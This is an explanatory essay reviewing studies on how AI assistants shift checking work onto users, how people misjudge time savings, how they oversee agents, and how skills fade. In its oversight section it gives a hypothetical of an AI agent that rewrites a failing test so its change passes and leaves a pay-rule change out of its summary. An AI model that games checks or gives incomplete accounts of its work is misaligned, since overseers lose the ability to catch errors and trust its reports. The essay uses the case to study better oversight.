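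Workers report this burden in other surveys too. In Founder Reports' survey of 2,078 employed adults, *Nearly half of U.S. workers* (2026), 45% had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* draws on a representative survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own, which leaves colleagues unaware that they may need to check it.

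In June 2026, business professors Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport extended the argument from single documents to whole companies. They described "knowledge decay", in which errors from AI-generated work build up in a company's records and staff stop trusting those records. It resembles verification debt that nobody has tracked. According to The Next Web, no controlled study has tested the idea.

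### Gains that remain after checking

AI can save users time overall, but that doesn't refute the third premise, which is about the time the leftover work takes. By Workday's figure, users keep 63% of the time they save, and 92% of the people in Zapier's survey said AI made them more productive. The manager with separate replies spends 8 minutes less than working alone would take, but 9 minutes more than a merged answer would require. None of these surveys separates combining from checking, so they can't show how large that loss is in practice.

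Experiments are a better guide to net gains than surveys because timing people until they hand in finished work includes any checking they did. Feigh accepts that economists have found real improvements in office work this way, although one randomized trial found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI. Feigh does not take these studies as proof of a universal verification "tax". Timed experiments still don't count the time of the colleague who receives the work afterwards.

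In principle, estimates for the whole economy should include that colleague's time. Rogelberg reports a February 2025 estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI made workers 33% more productive in each hour they used it, and raised overall productivity by 1.1%. The two figures are consistent if people used it for about one working hour in thirty. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but did find gains in customer service and software development. This does not rule out the St. Louis estimate, because an improvement of around 1% would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects a national economy.

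The gains also depend on who does the checking. *The verification divide* summarizes a randomized trial in Kenya that gave hundreds of small-business owners GPT-4 as an adviser over WhatsApp. Owners who were already doing well did roughly 15% better with it, while struggling owners did nearly 10% worse because they couldn't filter out the bad advice. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which is far from the result in either group.

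## Why users may not notice the effort

The fourth premise is that users do not notice the extra time they spend working from separate replies. In the payroll example, the manager spends 9 minutes more than they would with a merged answer. Someone who noticed this could ask for a merged answer next time or try another assistant.

The manager might misjudge the effort. After spending an afternoon merging a dozen replies, the manager may remember it as an hour, or believe that the job would have taken all day without AI. Alternatively, the assistant might hide the need for effort. If it gives one price on Monday and a different one on Thursday without mentioning the change, the manager may never learn that the two need reconciling. Researchers have mostly studied misjudgement, by comparing what people believe about their time or effort with a separate measurement.

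### Extra load that students did not report

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured how hard 20 computer science students worked as they read code with and without an AI assistant. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. Researchers have often used this method to study distraction in drivers.

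Each student read six programs, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one program of each length, they could ask Google's Gemini anything they liked on a second screen. They then had two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions without Gemini, with the code still in view. After each quiz, they rated the task's workload and difficulty on two standard questionnaires.

Students responded to the vibrations 12.7% more slowly when they read with Gemini than when they read alone. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when they no longer had Gemini, and 11.2% slower across both phases. They missed about 7% of the vibrations on tasks with Gemini and 3% on tasks without it. Yet their ratings of workload and difficulty did not clearly differ.

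White and colleagues suggest that the assistant gave students more work. As well as reading the code, they had to write prompts, read the explanations and decide whether to believe them. Many compared the explanation with the code, so they did a small amount of reconciling themselves. One student lost time on "the excessive and incomprehensive writing by the ai" and felt that reading the code alone would have taught them more.

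The slower responses during the quiz are harder to explain. About a quarter of the students largely relied on Gemini's explanations instead of reading the code, and White and colleagues think that students who used the assistant began the quiz with a weaker grasp of the program. But tiredness after a more demanding reading phase could also have slowed their responses.

The extra load did not visibly hurt students' quiz scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without it. But students answered all four questions correctly on about half the tasks, so the quiz was too easy to show much benefit or harm from the assistant. Some of the extra effort may have gone into learning.

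The evidence that AI increased the load is stronger than the evidence that students failed to notice. The researchers had 8,048 response times, about 67 per task, but only 120 sets of ratings, one per task. With so few ratings, they could have missed a small but real difference in how hard the tasks felt. Students also gave their ratings after the quiz, which they always took without Gemini, so they may have been rating the quiz more than the reading. Despite the paper's title, the ratings do not show that the tasks felt easier with AI.

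The setting may also have added to the load. Students had to look back and forth between two screens, and half of them said they rarely or never used language models. An experienced programmer with an assistant built into the code editor might find it less distracting. White and colleagues removed all responses made while students were typing prompts, which rules out the explanation that typing kept them from pressing the button. Including those responses would have raised the overall slowdown to 13.5%.

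### Time savings that people expect

In a preregistered study, Yu and colleagues had 836 people do short tasks alone or with GPT-4o, and asked another 401 to predict how long the same tasks would take. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task on average, but overall it made no clear difference to how long the tasks took.

People's predictions for working alone were within about 3 seconds of the true average, but tasks done with AI took 57.8 seconds longer than they predicted. They expected much less from human help, predicting that an imagined helper who was highly intelligent would save them only 17 seconds.

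AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks and no time on the easier ones. Three of the 24 tasks were clearly faster with AI: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarizing a long article and editing a long text. AI slowed people down on the logic problem, although the predicted saving was more than two minutes.

People were less accurate about how long a task took to do alone when it involved processing and synthesizing information. They underestimated the time by about 29 seconds, so for this kind of work they misjudged both their own speed and the assistant's.

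Participants who used AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, even though they saved no time overall. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse effort with time, so a task that feels easy also seems quick. But lower effort is itself a benefit, and a tired person might sensibly choose it over speed. The study did not measure effort in any other way, as the vibration task does, so it cannot show whether these ratings were wrong.

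### When people choose AI, and whether experience corrects them

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, looked at how often people turn to AI for simple tasks. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,691 people. In one, 498 people did four tasks each and could use a chatbot whenever they wanted. They used it for 47% of the tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. The gap was wider on easy tasks, at 38% against a predicted 20%, and some people used the chatbot to add 27 and 56.

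People may use AI less for such things in ordinary life than they did in the study. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, and the researchers counted a single prompt as using AI, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer they already had.

Another experiment compared predictions with results for both time and effort:

| | Alone, predicted | Alone, actual | With AI, predicted | With AI, actual |
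|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 99.0 | 93.7 | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Effort (seven-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, a saving small enough to be chance. They also overestimated how much it would reduce their effort (0.90 points instead of 0.62), but for a different reason. They knew how easy the task would be with AI but overestimated how hard it would be alone. Someone who dreads merging a dozen replies by hand may also be overestimating the effort.

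On easy tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. The experiment's design inflates this difference somewhat, because everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, including people who already knew the answer. Across all the tasks, the AI group spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds on the replies.

People may not correct these errors even after using AI and seeing how long it takes. To test this, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed slightly less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. People who chose AI for the easy tasks took about 7 seconds longer than those who worked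 alone, though slower workers may have been more likely to choose it.

A few minutes of experience made the misjudgement slightly worse. But the experiment gave people little to learn from, because the timer was hidden and nobody did the same task both ways. Longer experience may not help much either. In the study of 1,237 people, frequent AI users misjudged its time savings about as much as infrequent users.

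All of these tasks took less than five minutes, and most of the estimates came from people who had not yet done the tasks. A person can expect too much of AI and still notice afterwards that it fell short. To show that people don't notice the effort, a study would have to ask them after they finish the work.

### Developers who believed they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from these projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet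 in the code editor Cursor.

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%.

The slowdown figure is based on times the developers reported for each task, and screen recordings gave a similar result. The developers evidently knew roughly how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a task they have just finished with it. Similarly, even an accurate record of the afternoon would not show the manager with a dozen replies how much time a merged answer could have saved.

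The researchers labelled the recordings in steps of about 10 seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

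The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting again. Three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. But it is unclear whether the assistant could have done most of this work. The developers often said the problem was that it didn't have information they had never written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay.

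Some developers may have accepted slower work because it felt easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Reduced effort would explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down, but not why they believed it had made them faster.

The developers were also hard to help because they knew their projects extremely well, and AI seemed to slow them down most on the kinds of task they knew best. With only 16 developers in the study, the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

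### What METR found with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the slowdown seemed to have gone:

| Developers | Start of experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group of 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
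| 10 of the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data a poor guide to the true effect. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

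The missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected AI to save the most time, so the true savings are probably larger than the table suggests. It is hard to know how much larger, because developers chose what to hold back based on their own estimates of those savings, and the 2025 trial had shown how wrong such estimates can be. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown should be read as a result about the tools of early 2025.

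Models have improved further since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the improvement between models but not the total time AI saves.

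People's own estimates have risen as well. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times.

The difference could come from tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Suppose the manager uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken five by hand. The manager works five times as fast, but if nobody needs the chart, the hour is wasted.

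These estimates may not be far off. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimated time savings on those tasks at a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. But another AI model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, and METR treats the results as an upper limit.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. If so, telling people about the error may correct it better than experience does. The staff may also have overcorrected, or may do work that benefits less from AI.

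When METR published the survey in May 2026, the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had both measured people's time savings and asked the same people to estimate them. Developers who use newer tools may still overestimate their savings, but they are now more likely to be saving some time than losing it.

### Whether assistants hide the work

People misjudge what AI saves them, at least on tasks of a few minutes and in the work of experienced developers in early 2025. The experiments that found this compared working with AI to working without it, or one model to another. They are not evidence that assistants hide work from their users, because none varied how much an assistant disclosed about what it had left undone. The effort people misjudged was visible to them, in the prompts they wrote and the replies they read. Someone who expects too much of AI could make the same mistake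 with an assistant that disclosed everything it had left undone.

Users may well not see some of the work, as when an AI agent's automatic summary drops an instruction they gave. The user isn't told in that case, but the cause could be a software fault. Showing deliberate concealment would require evidence that the model or its developer knew about the remaining work and chose not to mention it.

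An experiment could test whether people underestimate the remaining work more when the assistant doesn't mention it. Two groups would get the same answer about payroll suppliers, but one group's would end with a note that two prices conflict and three others are unchecked. Everyone would estimate how much work remained before they could choose a supplier, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the time it took to reach a sound decision. If people without the note underestimated the work by more, the missing note would be part of the cause.

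Besides timing people, the researchers would have to check whether each person chose the right supplier. A manager who never learns about Monday's price spends no time reconciling it, so a missed conflict would look like time saved if the researchers only timed people.

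## How the division of work affects oversight

The fifth premise is that the work assistants leave to their users weakens oversight. A person who has to read and combine everything an AI produces may get tired and miss an error, but a polished summary can also hide one.

### Four thousand lines and a three-line summary

Suppose an engineer at a payroll supplier asks an AI agent to reorganize the code that calculates overtime. The agent changes 4,000 lines and adds a three-line summary saying that the calculation is now in a new module, the old code is gone, and all the tests pass. The summary is accurate, but it omits a change to the overtime rules. Part-time staff used to earn overtime once they exceeded their contracted hours, and under the new code they earn it only after 40 hours a week. The summary also doesn't mention that the agent rewrote the one test that would have failed because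 of this change.

The engineer could read every changed line, but at 400 lines an hour this would take ten hours, and the engineer might not reach the faulty line until the ninth. Reading a random tenth of the lines would take an hour but have only a one in ten chance of including the faulty line. The engineer could also read the summary, run the tests and approve the change within minutes, but then the part-time staff would probably be the first to notice the fault.

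*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent on six tasks each. Two of each person's tasks contained a defect with no obvious symptom. People resolved the defect in 28% of these tasks in the first of two rounds and in 51% in the second. Those who rated their knowledge of the programming language higher did better, but people who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

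*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. People felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of checks that could reveal the fault. In the overtime example, a generic check would be running the existing tests. It would be more revealing to run last month's payroll through the old and new code and list everyone whose pay differs. This could expose the error in minutes, as long as some part-time employee had worked extra hours that month. The agent could set up the comparison, but someone has to think to ask for it.

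### When there is too much to read

Many agents can also show records of their work, such as their reasoning text, their plans and the tools they used. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes these records as dense, long, quickly produced and spread across components that can change or disappear. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a model's reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive and had no summary. To check a step, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

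*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports user studies in which participants rated raw reasoning text from the AI model DeepSeek R1 as harder to interpret, more demanding and more frustrating than a summary or explanation of it.

Even a patient reader may misunderstand an AI's reasoning text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people took a 50-question test on which steps in such texts depended on which others. They did poorly, and neither a scientific background nor long deliberation helped.

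Better presentation can help people find errors faster without helping them find more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. People missed small errors that had large effects when they used a wordy display of the agent's steps with added summaries. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved is useful, but the added confidence could lead people to stop checking too soon.

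Systems that are about equally accurate can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Explanations and their length

A short explanation is a compromise between the full record and a bare answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people, most of them in professional jobs, judged whether each of GPT-5's responses to 15 reasoning questions was correct. The researchers had altered seven of the responses, keeping the reasoning but changing the conclusion so that it no longer followed.

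| Length of response | Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | Judged correctly when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 71.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% | 81.1% |
| Long | 30.7% | 79.5% |

People detected faulty responses most accurately when the responses were of medium length, around 70 words. Random guessing would catch half the errors, and people did barely better than that with medium responses and worse with shorter or longer ones. They often accepted a conclusion when the reasoning above it supported the opposite one.

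This does not make 70 words the ideal length. There were only seven faulty responses across three lengths, an average of two or three per length, and the medium ones may have contained more obvious errors. The longest response was only 150 words, far shorter than many chat answers.

Explanations may help more when readers can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where readers can compare an explanation with the passage. People who saw the AI's explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers and 60% for the AI alone. They corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors, though that was the best result for any kind of support in the study.

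Explanations did more harm in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), where people had no way to check the answer. Reasoning text and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only a format that gave arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. These results fit earlier research cited in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which found that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort.

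### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI to help with their own reasoning.

Their three experiments used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

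In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to a random subset of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short justification. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%.

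The third experiment tested a remedy in which some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people answered correctly, including when they chose not to consult the assistant.

| | Working alone | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
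| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm from wrong advice. People working alone also got more than half their answers wrong, so many who followed the assistant might have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the questions it got wrong. If the whole drop came from those questions, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations.

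The assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% with it and 65% without it, although about half its answers were wrong.

Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice. It lowered their accuracy, compared with working alone, by at least as much as it did without pay and feedback, because pay and feedback had improved their unaided answers too.

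Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Immediate feedback is also rare in ordinary work. A manager who accepts a wrong price for a payroll supplier may not find out until the first invoice arrives.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered people's accuracy both with and without the assistant, but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability were less likely to.

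People in these experiments solved puzzles, but a similar pattern appears when people judge AI output. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. People corrected the AI's errors less often when they had AI assistance. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that they caught 36.7% of errors alone and 20.6% with assistance. Because assistance helped when the AI was right, their overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% alone to 61.7% or 64.5% with assistance, depending on the assistant. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the drop in error correction.

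People are also likely to accept wrong suggestions on questions where the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 61.0% of the AI's wrong suggestions on such questions and 77.0% of its correct ones.

Overseers also need to recognize when they don't know enough to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% when people had AI advice, and correct answers fell from 27% to 9%. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors restored some of the "I don't know" responses, but people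 still gave far fewer than without AI.

### Prompts that make people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make users reason before they can proceed, like the checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" used in medicine. In earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, these features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

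Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools show when they carry out a request. 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing an article and analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the corresponding draft.

Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

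The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and gave the most accurate feedback. Its advantage was statistically clear over the group that considered a change or failure, but not over the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who identified assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that either prompt is better than none.

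The prompts did not clearly increase people's reported overall mental load. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the question about assumptions was "more annoying than helpful", and another said the question about a failed step had interrupted their thinking. However, seven of the 12 thought having no prompt was the least useful option. People may like being made to think even when it doesn't help them find errors.

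Metacognitive scaffolds are prompts that help people plan and monitor their own thinking. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) studied 297 people who each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. About half used a scaffold for the first brief. Before the AI wrote a draft, they had to specify the message, the reader and the result they wanted, and then choose how to break down the task.

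People with the scaffold wrote slightly better briefs, scoring about 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. They kept most of this advantage on the second brief, when nobody had the scaffold. Another AI model, which the researchers had calibrated against human ratings, scored the briefs. Three days later, people who had used the scaffold also seemed to remember the topics of their briefs better, though only 159 participants returned for this test.

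People who used the scaffold spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, 70% longer than the 16.4 minutes the others spent. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes. People who had used the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings might remove a feature that improved users' work.

Kewenig and colleagues measured the quality of the writing, not whether people caught errors. A scaffold might still help with oversight, because people who have written down what a good result must contain can compare the draft with what they wrote.

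### What an overseer can hand over

These experiments do not test the fifth premise directly. To test it, researchers would have to give overseers the same material in separate and merged form and count the errors they catch. The evidence suggests that long, disorganized output makes errors hard to find, but also that people accept too many errors when an AI gives them a finished answer.

Both problems may grow as AI does more research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes AI-generated research look correct to human judges, and that its errors may differ from those reviewers know from human work. Reviewers may also have to check a lot of it quickly. This is an argument about what could go wrong, not a measurement. A better summary would not solve the problem if the same training made the summary persuasive even when it was wrong.

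An overseer can hand over much of the synthesis if they can trace the result back to its sources. What they need depends on the step:

| Step | What could go wrong unnoticed | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | The agent leaves the new overtime rule out of its summary | A complete list of changed files and tests, made by ordinary software |
| Condensing | The summary mentions the rule but not that it affects part-time staff | A link from each statement to the code it describes |
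| Reconciling | The assistant uses Thursday's price and drops Monday's | Both prices, with their dates and sources |
| Combining | The total cost omits a fee | The figures and the formula, so that anyone can recalculate it |

Choosing what to include is the riskiest step to hand over completely to an AI, because checking every statement in a summary won't reveal what the summary leaves out. An overseer needs a way to look for omissions that does not depend on the AI's choice of what matters.

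The overseer should also decide what counts as correct and what to check, although the AI can suggest checks. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends that the person first work out an answer independently and keep it as a verified reference, then introduce a known error and test whether the AI finds it. Where results differ, the paper advises recalculating them from the original inputs and tracing the difference to quoted evidence. Nobody could do this for all 4,000 lines, but the engineer could work out one part-time employee's overtime by hand before reading the agent's summary, if they still had the skill.

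Employers could also use planted errors to test their overseers. If reviewers found only a quarter of the defects a company had planted in its own code, the company would know that their approval meant little. It would have to remove the planted defects afterwards.

Random checks are better at showing whether an assistant is generally reliable than at finding a single serious error. Suppose a supplier comparison contains 40 figures and four are wrong. Checking ten figures at random gives a 70% chance of finding at least one error, but if only one figure is wrong, the chance falls to 25%. A manager should therefore always check the figures that would change the decision, such as price and contract length, and pick a few others at random.

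Doing part of the work themselves may also help people stay attentive. Wang and colleagues mention a note-taking experiment in which highly automated notes saved people effort but reduced their later comprehension, which they need for checking the AI's work. Partial help from AI kept them more engaged.

For the overtime change, the agent could have replaced its three-line summary with about ten lines that said part-time staff now earn overtime only after 40 hours, pointed to the code responsible and the rewritten test, and listed the employees whose pay last month would have been different. The engineer could then have read this in a minute, checked one payslip by hand, and asked whether anyone had meant to change the rule.

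## What happens to users' skill

The sixth premise is that the work assistants leave to their users changes what those users can do on their own. For example, an engineer who wants to check a payslip by hand has to know how to calculate overtime. This premise creates a difficulty for the whole criticism, because if people build skill by selecting, reconciling and combining information themselves, an assistant that does all of this may harm them more than one that leaves some of it undone.

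Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines skill as what a person can do without the tool, including after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The change in skill over a period of AI use is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is the person's unaided ability before the period and K₁ is their unaided ability after it. The quality of the work they produce with AI is a separate quantity, and the two can move in opposite directions. The high school students who did 17% worse than others after losing access to GPT-4 had done 48% better while they were practising with it.

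Using AI can make people lose a skill they had, or learn less than they would have by practising without it. Most experiments compare AI users with people who practised without AI, so a lower score among the AI users often means only that they learned less.

### Effort that teaches and effort that doesn't

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder but make learning last longer. Fan's examples are recalling material from memory, monitoring one's work and correcting one's errors. When an assistant takes over these activities, users lose the learning that comes from them.

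Other effort teaches very little. Suppose the manager works out that Thursday's price for a payroll supplier is higher than Monday's because it includes cover for part-time staff. That teaches the manager something about how suppliers charge, but scrolling through a dozen replies to find Monday's price does not. The scrolling is extraneous load, which a better layout could remove while leaving the reasoning to the manager.

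More effort doesn't guarantee more learning, either. The students who worked harder when reading code with Gemini scored no better on the quiz afterwards. An assistant can also leave too much to its users. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Those who were told what to change had nearly three times the odds of revising it, compared with those who received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the prompts.

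### Learning from a summary or from web links

The most direct evidence on letting AI do the synthesis comes from seven experiments with 10,462 people, which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published in *PNAS Nexus* in October 2025. Participants learned about a topic from either an AI's synthesis or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it for a friend. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the AI users consistently came away with shallower knowledge. The researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and software that analysed the text.

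Melumad and Yun gave both groups identical facts in some of the experiments, to rule out the possibility that the AI had left out useful information. The difference between the groups remained, and they attribute it to the format. According to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), a ready-made summary discourages people from finding and combining sources for themselves. Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that getting a polished synthesis "feels like effortless learning".

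In an experiment described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice written after using AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The participants had little reason to try hard, though. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, they received the same pay however good their advice was. The early experiments also used hypothetical situations, but the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants.

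These experiments measured how well people knew one topic, not how well they could synthesize the next one. Shallow knowledge of payroll may satisfy someone choosing a payroll supplier, but it would be a poor basis for advising others or noticing when the AI's summary is wrong.

### Working alone after brief help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on what people do after they lose access to an AI assistant. In the experiments, 1,222 people in the US worked on either fraction problems or reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admission test. Some worked alone throughout. The others could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 5 to 12 problems, depending on the experiment. GPT-5 already had each fraction problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?"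 and copy the reply.

The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. An asterisk in the table marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI throughout | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI throughout |
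|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10%* | 7%* |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm because it excluded more weak solvers from the group working alone than from the group with AI. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve 3 without knowing any arithmetic. This rule and an attention check removed 25% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI.

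The second experiment excluded participants based on a short test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. Since 12% of the AI group said they never used the assistant, the effect on those who did was probably nearer 7 points. The difference in skipped problems was no longer clear, although it was clear in the reading experiment, which also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips.

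At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | Not reported |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

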